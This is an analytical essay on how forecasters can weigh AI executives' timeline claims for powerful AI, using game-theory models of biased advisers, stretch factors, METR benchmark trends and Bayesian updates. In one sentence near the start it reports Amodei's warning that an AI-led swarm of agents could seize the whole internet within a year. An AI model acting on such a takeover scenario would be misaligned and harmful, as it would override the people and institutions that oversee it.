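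Kersting thinks warnings serve the same purpose, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to run makes everyone dependent on it. Warnings can also attract staff. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits chose the company because it was known for some responsible practice.

AI companies' projections are not always too optimistic. Anthropic's revenue projections, for example, were repeatedly too low. But low projections can also be self-serving, as when managers guide analysts toward numbers the company can beat. An executive might gain from both an early date for general AI and a low target for next year's sales. The incentive argument is therefore hard to refute, because it can explain errors in both directions.

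Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University gave Barfield the more innocent explanation that optimists are more likely to join AI companies, as may have happened with Anthropic's staff. Executives' dates would then be too early even if everyone were sincere. A forecaster who corrects those dates can probably rely on a sincere optimist to keep making the same error, but a strategic executive who notices the correction can name an even earlier date to offset it.

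### Reasons to say later, and reasons to warn

An early date can also hurt a company by alarming the public, inviting regulation and giving investors grounds to sue if they bought shares because of it. Ortutay (*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, making accidents and regulatory intervention more likely. Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) thinks the company played down the danger in that document to look as much like a normal business as possible.

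Some executives want to warn people. In January 2026, Semafor reported on a 19,000-word essay in which Amodei argued that world-transforming AI could be two years away and might lead to disaster. In September, Ortutay reports, he warned that an AI-led swarm of agents might be able to seize the whole internet in as little as six months to a year.

Even a sincere warning can mislead, because someone who wants governments to prepare in time has reason to name the earliest plausible date instead of the most likely one. Suppose an executive privately expects an AI milestone in 2031, with a standard deviation of three years. That forecast implies a 10% chance that the milestone comes before early 2027, so the executive can honestly say that it "could" happen by then. A listener who takes that date for the executive's best guess places the guess four years too early.

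Critics doubt that the warnings are sincere. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) lists the objections. Some critics called the request virtue signaling or an attempt at regulatory capture, meaning that the companies wanted rules that would favor them. Others asked why the industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself.

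### What a biased adviser can still convey

Listeners can learn something from an adviser even when they know the adviser is biased. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled an informed adviser whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's and who faces no penalty for lying. They proved that such an adviser conveys only a range that contains the truth, and that listeners can learn more when the adviser's interests are closer to their own.

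In a version about AI, listeners know that a milestone will arrive within 12 years and consider every date in that period equally likely. The executive knows the true date and wants listeners to expect the milestone a year earlier than it will arrive. Listeners know that the executive wants this.

Listeners can't rely on exact dates here. If they believed the dates, the executive would subtract a year, and if they added the year back, the executive would subtract two. A rough statement can still be credible. Suppose "soon" means within eight years and "late" means in eight to twelve years. Listeners who hear "soon" expect the milestone in four years, the middle of the range, and those who hear "late" expect it in ten.

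An executive who knows that the milestone is exactly eight years away would like listeners to expect it in seven. If listeners take "soon" to mean four years and "late" to mean ten, both words are three years off from seven, so neither is better for the executive. "Soon" is better if the milestone is less than eight years away, and "late" is better if it is more than eight. The executive therefore uses both words truthfully.

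In the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, Wolitzky (2024) shows that in examples of this kind, each range is longer than the next by four times the bias. Applying this rule to the 12 years gives the most that listeners could learn.

| How much too early the executive wants listeners' expectations to be | Ranges that listeners can tell apart, in years from now |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0–4.4, 4.4–7.8, 7.8–10.2, 10.2–11.6, 11.6–12 |
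| 6 months | 0–6, 6–10, 10–12 |
| 1 year | 0–8, 8–12 |
| 2 years | 0–10, 10–12 |
| 3 years or more | None |

"Soon" is the least precise thing a biased executive can say, because the range of dates nearest the present is always the widest. A late date goes against the executive's interest and is more informative. If an executive wants people to expect the milestone as early as possible regardless of the truth, which is roughly how Marcus sees Musk, listeners learn nothing from the executive's dates.

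In this model, one or two misses hardly matter. If an executive with a bias of one year says "two years", a forecaster can infer only that the milestone is less than eight years away. If it hasn't arrived after three, the literal date was wrong, but the milestone may still arrive within eight. The forecaster should have treated the date as a rough range from the start, so the miss is little reason to trust the executive even less.

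The model leaves out an executive's wish to look competent, but adding it may not help. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) studies experts who care only about appearing well informed. These experts can credibly convey which way their evidence points but not how strong it is, and listeners are slow to learn how able the experts are.

### Why a few misses don't expose a liar

In *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque (1992) considered an insider who makes repeated statements to investors. Because insiders' information is imperfect, even honest ones sometimes make false statements. A dishonest insider can therefore pass off lies as honest mistakes and mislead investors repeatedly "without ever being fully found out".

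The economist Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) models a dishonest adviser who sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to profit from it. In a simple example that shows how slowly listeners learn, half of all executives are honest and half are opportunists. Each has private evidence, correct 70% of the time, about whether a milestone will arrive within two years. Honest executives say "soon" only when their evidence points that way. Opportunists also say it half the time when their evidence points the other way.

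When no milestone is coming, an honest executive says "soon" 30% of the time, by mistake. An opportunist says it 65% of the time, because he makes the same mistakes and also says "soon" in half of the other 70% of cases. If an executive says "soon" and the milestone doesn't arrive, the chance that the executive is honest falls from 50% to 30/(30 + 65), or 32%, by Bayes' rule. A second, independent miss lowers it to 18%.

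| How often the private evidence is right | Chance of honesty after one miss | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 15% | 3% |
| 70% | 32% | 18% |
| 60% | 36% | 25% |

If insiders had perfect evidence, one miss would show that an executive had lied. The weaker their evidence is, the harder it is to tell a lie from an honest mistake, and nobody has very good evidence about AI several years ahead. One or two misses should therefore noticeably lower a forecaster's trust, but they can't show whether the executive lied. Two misses from the same talk, like Amodei's on code, should lower trust by less than the table implies because they are not independent.

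Even a correct prediction of "soon" doesn't make an executive look more honest. In the example, it lowers the probability that the executive is honest from 50% to 45%, because opportunists say "soon" more often than honest people do. Saying "not soon" raises that probability to 67%, whether or not the prediction comes true. Morris found the same pattern in his own model and concluded that an honest adviser may be tempted to lie to avoid looking biased. Similarly, an executive who expects powerful AI next year might say three years. An adviser who cares enough about reputation ends up conveying no information.

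Benabou and Laroque's model is an imperfect analogy for AI executives. It assumes that the insider's interests always oppose the listener's, as Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) note in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, but an AI executive has no reason to mislead anyone when the milestone is near. In Mathevet and colleagues' own model, advisers with a very high reputation lie whenever it suits them and listeners still believe them, so a good record does not guarantee honesty.

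### Do dates follow money or models?

Dates chosen to raise money should move with funding rounds and share sales, while dates based on evidence should move when models improve. Anthropic's record is inconclusive. In March 2025 the company expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and according to Redwood Research, its co-founder Jack Clark confirmed in September that something like this was still its view. Amodei's statement in January 2026 that it "could be two years away" points to early 2028. Anthropic's stated date therefore stayed the same or moved slightly later while the company raised huge sums, which according to Mowshowitz reached $141 billion in all by October 2026. That is some evidence against the financial motive, but Amodei's wording is too vague to show that he had changed his mind.

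The timing of another statement looks more suspicious. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, the company published a paper on the speed of AI progress around the time it filed confidentially to sell shares. Anthropic wrote that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before, and warned that unknown bottlenecks could slow progress. Even if the company chose the moment to suit investors, its numbers were sound, since METR had independently measured similar growth.

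Altman's view changed in the direction that would be expected from model results. In an interview published around the start of September 2026, he said he now thought AI might be on a short-term path to superintelligence, which he had not thought a year earlier. OpenAI needed money in both years, so that need alone doesn't explain the change. Marcus is unimpressed, noting that 13 months before the interview Altman was already comparing GPT-5 to someone with a PhD.

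There are too few public dates to tell whether fundraising influences when executives change their timelines. AI companies raise money so often that almost any statement falls near a funding round. If an executive changes a date four times and half of all months are close to a round, at least three of the changes would fall in those months 31% of the time by chance, and all four would 6% of the time. A better test would need every dated statement from several executives over many years, along with the dates of funding rounds and internal model results.

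Comparing people with similar interests is a little more informative. In early 2025, while Meta was spending heavily on AI, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told reporters that scaling up language models alone would not produce human-level AI. Amodei and Altman compete for the same investors and researchers, yet Amodei was predicting powerful AI within two years when Altman, by his own account, did not expect superintelligence soon. In late 2025, Greenblatt knew of no AI company besides Anthropic with an official date for general AI. He also knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark who had such short timelines, though many of their colleagues had timelines that were only somewhat longer.

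A shared motive might explain why executives as a group give earlier dates than most academics, but not why they differ so much from one another. Temperament and private evidence must also matter, though about half a dozen leaders are too few to tell how much.

### What a falsehood would cost

Lying is riskier for executives in some settings than in others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two extremes that economists have studied: talk in which people can lie without penalty, and disclosure in which they can withhold facts but can't lie. Most real statements fall between the two. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds that people usually communicate through several channels at once, only some of which let them misreport without penalty. A forecaster can therefore compare what a company says in each channel.

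| Statement | What a falsehood could cost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interview remark | Embarrassment, if someone checks | Amodei's "absolutely true" about AI writing 90% of the code |
| Blog post or essay | A written record for critics to quote | Anthropic's "we expect" powerful AI by early 2027 |
| Submission to a government | Officials' trust | "Could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| System card (a technical report on a new model) | Contradiction by staff or outside evaluators | Results on how much Claude speeds up staff |
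| Securities filing | Lawsuits and penalties | Claude's share of Anthropic's code contributions |

Greenblatt argued for such a ranking after Amodei's remarks about code. In his post for Redwood Research, he said he believed specific, precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because "there are more mechanisms that prevent falsehoods". He put little trust in Amodei's offhand statements, even about simple facts, and least of all when Amodei had something to gain. He inferred from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, for example, that staff thought Claude made them 20% to 40% faster, at a time when it was probably writing about half of their merged code. Someone who had heard only the interviews would have expected a much larger gain.

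However, a company can still be vague even when lying would have serious consequences. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, doesn't define code "contributions". Those consequences can also lead a company to list unlikely risks, because leaving a risk out may bring a lawsuit, while including an unlikely one has almost no downside. Anthropic's section on risks fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX. It runs to 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). The risks include human extinction and damage to Amodei's reputation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Forecasters can rely on a prospectus for revenue and other present facts, but they can't infer that executives think a risk is likely because it is listed.

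In a footnote, Greenblatt compared three statements of Anthropic's date for powerful AI, each made with a different level of confidence. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. In its formal submission to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a blog post about the submission, the company changed this to "we expect" and cited Amodei's essay for a claim that isn't in it.

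As the ranking predicts, the strongest wording appeared in the blog post, where an error would have milder consequences than in the submission. But the submission also has a bold sentence: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." Greenblatt thought this implied perhaps an 80% chance before January 2029. So formal documents are not always more cautious, though this sentence allows about two more years than the blog post.

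The choice of wording changes how much a miss would count. Greenblatt took the company to mean about 50% for early 2027, but thought the weaker phrases could mean 25%. His own estimate in late 2025 was about 6%. If early 2027 passes without powerful AI, he outscores someone who said 50% by 0.9 bits, but someone who said 25% by only 0.3. A grader who quotes the blog post would therefore count the miss as nearly three times as much evidence as one who quotes the submission.

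### What executives do

Executives' spending might show what they really believe, since acting on a belief can cost more than stating it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the September 2026 rate, so the company must expect its revenue to grow greatly. But the purchases could pay off without powerful AI if enough customers want somewhat better versions of today's models. Executives are also spending mostly other people's money, and they may buy chips for fear that a rival will get them first.

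If a company spends less than its executive's timeline seems to justify, the executive may still believe the timeline. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic didn't buy more computing if powerful AI was so close. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 to $10 billion in 2025. If a company growing at that rate buys computing for next year's expected revenue and the revenue arrives a year late, it has a tenth of the income it planned on. An executive could be fairly confident of an early date and still refuse to risk bankruptcy over a one-year delay.

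Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars against his 2024 prediction and again against his 2026 one, and Musk answered neither offer. Forecasters should treat his silence as very weak evidence that he doubted his predictions. He would probably have ignored the offers whatever he believed, because a million dollars means almost nothing to him, and accepting would have given a critic publicity and started an argument about terms.

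Anthropic decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving models to safety work.

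The delay makes sense if Amodei thinks the next model could be dangerous, and Anthropic gives up enough by delaying to suggest that his warnings are sincere. The delay also goes further than the prospectus filed a month earlier, in which, as Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. But the company also benefits. A reputation for safety brings in recruits, and Amodei announced the delay in an essay proposing new legislation. The delay also doesn't show when Anthropic expects powerful AI, because a company might want better security for its next model whether it expected powerful AI in 2027 or in 2032.

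The delay could also serve as an excuse if powerful AI doesn't arrive by early 2027, though six weeks would explain only a small part of a miss of a year or more.

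## Weighing the claims for 2027 to 2030

Anthropic's date for powerful AI is the earliest among the current claims. The others range from the end of 2027 to 2030, and no two describe exactly the same event.

| Speaker | Made | Claim | Stated date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "We expect" |
| Elon Musk, xAI | August 2026 | AI does anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | None given |
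| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65% |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A goal |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | Fully automated AI research and development | End of 2028 | Over 60% |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | None given |
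| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2025 | Models that do things people can't | 2030 | "Very surprised" otherwise |

Legg's figure is provisional and comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). By "minimal AGI" he means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people expect of an ordinary person, a lower bar than Hassabis's. The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's estimate of two to three years in October, and Altman gave his date to the German newspaper Die Welt. Clark's probability for 2028 comes from X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, an AI-generated article from gentic.news, adds that Clark put the chance at about 30% by the end of 2027.

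Clark's numbers are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's date for powerful AI. On Greenblatt's reading of the company's definition, powerful AI could do virtually all AI research and development by itself, so it can't be more likely by a given date than fully automated research is. If Clark gives automated research a 30% chance by the end of 2027, he must give powerful AI a much lower chance by early 2027. Yet in September 2025 he still stood by a date of roughly early 2027. Either his forecast has since moved later, or "we expect" never meant even odds.

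OpenAI's goal is more modest than Clark's milestone because the system it describes would work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment. When the company announced the date, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called it an internal goal and said "we absolutely may be quite wrong", according to Redwood Research.

Altman's 2030 claim has arguably come true already, since in September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. His remark that AGI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029, is harder to satisfy and more useful to a forecaster.

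### Stretching the dates

The next table applies stretch factors of 1, 2 and 3 to the time between each claim and its predicted date, and compares the results with a fixed one-year delay. It treats "early 2027" as March 2027 and "2030" as the start of that year. Legg and Clark gave probabilities, so their dates show when the event would have the stated probability of having happened.

| Claim | On time | Twice as long | Three times as long | One year late |
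|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2027 | March 2029 | March 2031 | March 2028 |
| Musk | End of 2027 | April 2029 | August 2030 | End of 2028 |
| Legg (65%) | End of 2027 | February 2029 | March 2030 | End of 2028 |
| OpenAI | March 2028 | August 2030 | January 2033 | March 2029 |
| Clark (60%) | End of 2028 | August 2031 | March 2034 | End of 2029 |
| Hassabis | October 2028 to October 2029 | October 2030 to October 2032 | October 2032 to October 2035 | October 2029 to October 2030 |
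| Altman | Start of 2030 | Spring 2034 | Summer 2038 | Start of 2031 |

For Musk and Legg, doubling the horizon gives nearly the same date as adding a year. For OpenAI the two methods differ by 17 months, and for Altman by more than three years. Multiplying can also go badly wrong over a long horizon, as in Altman's row, where tripling gives 2038 for something that has arguably happened.

The past misses don't show which method is right. The agents Altman predicted arrived at OpenAI after about 17 months instead of 12, and AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code after about 14 months instead of 4.5. The second claim's delay in months was about twice the first's (9.5 against 5), and so was its stretch factor (3.1 against 1.4). Musk's 2024 claim is at least 11 months late so far.

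Forecasters have reasons to expect smaller factors on longer claims. Some causes of delay in short-term claims, such as security reviews and old habits, don't grow with the horizon. Progress has also sped up. Suppose OpenAI's goal needed 58 months of work at the pace of October 2025, twice what the company allowed. About 13 months have passed, leaving 45. If progress now runs at 1.9 times the old rate, METR's main estimate for Anthropic, the remaining work takes just under two years and OpenAI reaches its goal in November 2028 instead of August 2030. That date is probably too early, since OpenAI must have counted on some speedup when it chose March 2028.

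Longer claims could also have larger factors, because they cover harder events. Greenblatt expected AI companies to struggle with a long tail of skills that most tasks don't need but full automation does. He thought powerful AI might arrive one to four years after the automation of engineering. The misses on code provide no evidence about that period.

Restating a claim also pushes back its adjusted deadline. Doubling the lead time of Musk's 2024 prediction gives a deadline of October 2027, while doubling that of his 2026 prediction gives April 2029. The newer claim is somewhat more demanding, but that hardly explains an 18-month difference. This is another reason to keep the oldest version of a repeated claim.

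### Working back from Anthropic's date

A forecaster can start checking a claim before its date passes. In November 2025, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's claim about a 6% chance and worked out what the world should look like during 2026 if Anthropic was right.

He first made the definition testable. Powerful AI would be able to do virtually all AI research and development, most remote scientific research at any given company, and the vast majority of remote white-collar work. He would count the claim as clearly false if AI plainly couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

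Greenblatt took the milestones from the *AI 2027* scenario, which reaches something like powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that reality was about four months behind the scenario, so he had to fit roughly 27 months of its events into the 17 months before March 2027. He compressed the schedule to about 60% of its length and filled in the details partly by judgment. The resulting schedule is his guess at what Anthropic's view implies. Anthropic never endorsed it, and Greenblatt complained that the company had published hardly any intermediate predictions.

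| Date | What should have happened | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as productive; AI does most day-long tasks inside the company | In November, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as productive; AI does most two-week tasks | In November, OpenAI's agents still failed 75% of complex inference coding tasks |
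| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as productive; AI does most tasks that take many months | Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12 times |
| October or November 2026 | AI completes huge, easily checked software projects from scratch | Partly reached by spring |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Not reached on public evidence |

The OpenAI figures come from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They bear closely on the June milestone because Greenblatt's example for that month was an inference task, meaning work on the software that runs a trained model. AI would have to write an efficient, production-ready version of this software for an unfamiliar chip, and succeed more often than not. OpenAI's agents were much less successful at inference tasks than at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time.

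Naam's analysis is even less flattering. He compares an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, at 80% success, with figures from real work at OpenAI and Google. His ratios imply that the agents could reach 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Greenblatt's September milestone was for agents to finish 90% of tasks that take a few weeks. Naam considers the objections that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible for anyone. These could narrow the gap between his figures and the milestone, but they would have to explain a factor of several hundred.

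The evidence on speed points the other way. Greenblatt thought that making engineers effectively ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. Lifland and colleagues calculated the same speedup from AI for Anthropic in November 2026. By Greenblatt's conversion, Anthropic's engineers might be about ten times as fast, twice the September milestone.

Anthropic seems to have got the acceleration roughly on schedule, while OpenAI's agents fell far short of the independence that Greenblatt expected to accompany it. The two kinds of evidence come from different companies, and Anthropic's task data could look better than OpenAI's. Staff may also get a great deal done by directing many unreliable agents. In that case, forecasters should track speed and independence separately.

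Missing the December milestone should lower anyone's confidence in the early-2027 date. A forecaster might have given the date a 50% chance, and thought the milestone 80% likely if Anthropic was right and 10% likely if it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the miss lowers that 50% to 18%. Greenblatt's 6% would fall by less, because he thought powerful AI that early would probably need a sudden breakthrough, which could produce it without the milestones being met first. Even if Anthropic's schedule had held through June, he would have raised his estimate only to about 15%.

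In its prospectus in early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. According to Cotra, the threshold is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Even if it has, a doubled pace is still some way short of AI that does the research alone. A probability near Greenblatt's original 6% still looks reasonable for early 2027, because the speedup was larger than he expected but very little time is left.

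### The skeptic's own record

Most of Greenblatt's own forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. He mainly extended trends, and expected December 2026 to look much like what the schedule above shows for March 2026.

The METR trend Greenblatt used implied that AI would have a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% success at the end of 2026. AI reached three hours at 80% success in April, about five months into a predicted 13-month wait, which gives a stretch factor of about 0.4. Claude Mythos Preview also reached 16 hours at 50% success well before the end of the year. Greenblatt expected AI companies to have annualized revenue of around $100 billion by May 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed that in July 2026, which also gives a factor of about 0.4. He expected AI to make engineers about 1.75 times as productive by the end of 2026, far below what Anthropic's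 staff report.

He may have been too optimistic about ordinary work inside the companies. He thought that by December AI would typically complete internal tasks nearly a day long, but in November OpenAI's agents were finishing fewer than half of much shorter ones.

METR's latest figures confirm the fast trend. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They were also improving on hard-to-score work, but from a lower level. For example, Newsroom America reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

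The 27 hours and the forecast of 16 are not quite comparable, because METR has changed its tasks since Greenblatt wrote. METR used its original set for models up to November 2025. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The November update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Cotra also points out that METR often estimates how long people need for the longest tasks, because it has no measured times for them.

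ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such problems matter and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, so 27 hours could be 12 or 62. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better people, which could bias the doubling time.

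A forecaster can therefore rely more on the speed of growth than on the level, but shouldn't project a current level by applying the growth rate to an earlier one. Starting from a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, a doubling every 3.6 months gives 47 hours by November 2026, far more than 27. The gap may arise because the doubling time describes only the recent models, or because the new tasks are harder for their length. Fithian recommends reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots, especially as METR and others add longer tasks.

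### How Greenblatt changed his mind

In November 2025 Greenblatt wrote down how different outcomes should change people's views. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his dates slightly later, and Anthropic should treat its view as dramatically falsified. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the schedule, he should move earlier and Anthropic should move later. Progress in 2026 mostly fell between the two, so by this rule the two sides should now be closer together.

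Greenblatt followed the rule. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he raised his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Two generations of models had beaten his expectations, and he had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years, provided the results were easy to check.

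AI does well on such projects because it can write its own tests and keep improving the software until it passes them. Single mistakes don't matter much, since the tests expose them. Greenblatt tried this on two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, and the AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of work. On a hard AI research task, it made only a few days to a little over a week of progress, because it wasn't good at finding ideas or choosing which to pursue.

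Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on easily checked projects to be about four times METR's figure. By the spring it was around 20 times, and possibly over 100. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, the horizon was a half or a third of METR's figure. He didn't think the gap on ordinary tasks was growing quickly, but Naam's figures for June to October suggest that it has since grown quickly at OpenAI.

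Greenblatt has since set himself another rule. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists his later post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines*. METR's November findings make that condition look much more plausible than it did when he wrote the April post.

### Rival ways of using the claims

*Ignoring executives and extending trends* works best for quantities with years of measurements, such as benchmark scores and revenue. In the 2022 tournament, even the median forecast was no more accurate than a simple trend line, and an outsider can check every step of the method. Forecasters lose little by ignoring Musk when he makes general predictions, because his date has stayed a year or two away since 2024. His newest prediction can be tested against ten challenges for AI that Marcus set with Miles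 Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, at the end of 2024. They are to be judged by the end of 2027, which is also Musk's deadline. A system that is superhuman at everything digital ought to pass every challenge that doesn't need a body.

But trends have to connect to the event in the claim, and forecasters disagree about how. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without its software engineers, or whether any finite one would. The group therefore prefers to track how much AI speeds engineers up and extrapolate the trend in the excess over normal speed. If engineers go from 1.5 times normal speed to 2 and then 3, the excess doubles each time, from 0.5 to 1 to 2. This measure is closer to the event, but it still relies on the impressions of people at AI companies. Greenblatt's record also shows that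 a careful forecaster can extend a trend and still predict much slower progress than occurs.

*Correcting the date and continuing to listen* suits claims that tend to be wrong in a known way, especially claims about what a speaker's own company will do. Research on earnings guidance supports this policy, because investors learned more from managers whose errors were consistent than from managers who were accurate but less consistent. Todd's version is to expect a wait of one to three times the stated one, but all the evidence for that range comes from waits of less than two years.

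Weighting each speaker separately would be the fairest approach if the records were longer, and it already makes sense for speakers who give probabilities. Clark gives 60% and Greenblatt 26% to nearly the same event, the full automation of research by the end of 2028, and the outcome will help show whom to believe. Greenblatt will outscore Clark by 0.9 bits if it hasn't happened by then, and Clark will win by 1.2 bits if it has. Legg put the probability of AGI by about 2028 at 50% in 2025 and 65% in November 2026, so forecasters can also see which way his evidence moved him. The records of Musk, Altman and Amodei are too short to rank them, so their estimates should stay close to the group's average.

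In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan instead expect human and organizational change to set the pace of AI's effects. They accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between what AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results fit this view, as do the lack of any large effect on GDP and the slow spread of coding agents through ordinary businesses. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that METR's results didn't surprise him, according to Newsroom America.

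This is the best policy for claims about jobs, productivity and the wider economy, and executives would have avoided several of their misses by following it. It is less useful for the current claims, most of which are about what AI will be able to do. An AI company that wants to automate its own research also faces few of the obstacles that slow down a bank or a hospital.

A forecaster can use the policies together by taking a trend as the prior, correcting the executive's date before combining it with that prior, and allowing extra years if the claim is about the economy.

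### One claim carried through

1. Before reading the claim, write down a date and a range for the event, using trends and forecasters outside the companies.
2. Record the exact wording, the day of the claim, the definition and who will judge it. If the speaker is repeating an old belief, use the oldest version.
3. Choose a stretch factor from claims of the same kind, and check the result against a fixed delay.
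4. Combine the corrected date with the prior, giving it less weight if the prior already reflects what executives have said.
5. Name an event that should come before the date if the claim is right, and decide in advance how much it will count.

OpenAI's automated AI researcher is a good case, because the claim has a date, a rough definition and a relevant record.

The prior is based on two outside forecasts in Greenblatt's spring update of when a leading AI company would be better off losing all its researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. Cotra's median was early 2030 and Greenblatt's was early 2031. OpenAI's researcher would still have human supervisors, so it should come somewhat sooner than this related milestone. The prior therefore centers on December 2029, three years away, and that wait is uncertain by a factor of 2 either way.

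OpenAI announced the goal in the same livestream as its goal of a research intern, which it met on time. But that is by OpenAI's own assessment, and other executives' claims have often run late, so a stretch factor of 1.5 seems a fair compromise. That moves the claimed date from March 2028 to June 2029. With the same errors as in the earlier stretch-factor calculation, the claim gets a weight of 0.39, and the combined forecast is September 2029. The middle two-thirds of the range run from July 2028 to October 2031.

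| Assumption changed | Central forecast | Chance by the end of March 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | September 2029 | 8% |
| Stretch factor of 1 | February 2029 | 18% |
| Stretch factor of 2 | March 2030 | 5% |
| Stretch factor of 3 | November 2030 | 2% |
| Fixed delay of one year | August 2029 | 9% |
| Prior centered on December 2027 | May 2028 | 44% |
| Prior centered on December 2034 | January 2032 | Under 1% |

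Raising the factor from 1 to 3 moves the forecast by 21 months. Changing the prior from December 2027, which is close to the AI Futures Project's current view, to December 2034 moves it by more than three and a half years. Most of the disagreement about OpenAI's goal is therefore about the state of AI, and only a modest part is about how reliable Altman is. The weight matters even less in the main case. Halving it to about 0.2 delays the forecast by only a month, because the corrected claim and the prior are six months apart.

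Step 5 needs an event that OpenAI will report anyway. OpenAI now publishes how often its agents finish research tasks of different lengths, most recently in its November post. Working alone, the agents finish 46% of tasks of two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon at roughly three hours. If that doubled every 3.6 months, as METR's benchmark horizons do, it would reach about 60 hours by the end of March 2028, or a week and a half of a researcher's time. Naam's evidence suggests that it will grow more slowly.

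A suitable test might be whether the agents can finish week-long tasks alone half the time by the end of 2027. Suppose the forecaster thinks they have an 80% chance of passing if OpenAI is going to meet its goal and a 20% chance if it isn't. Passing would raise the probability that OpenAI meets its goal from 8% to 26%, and failing would lower it to 2%.
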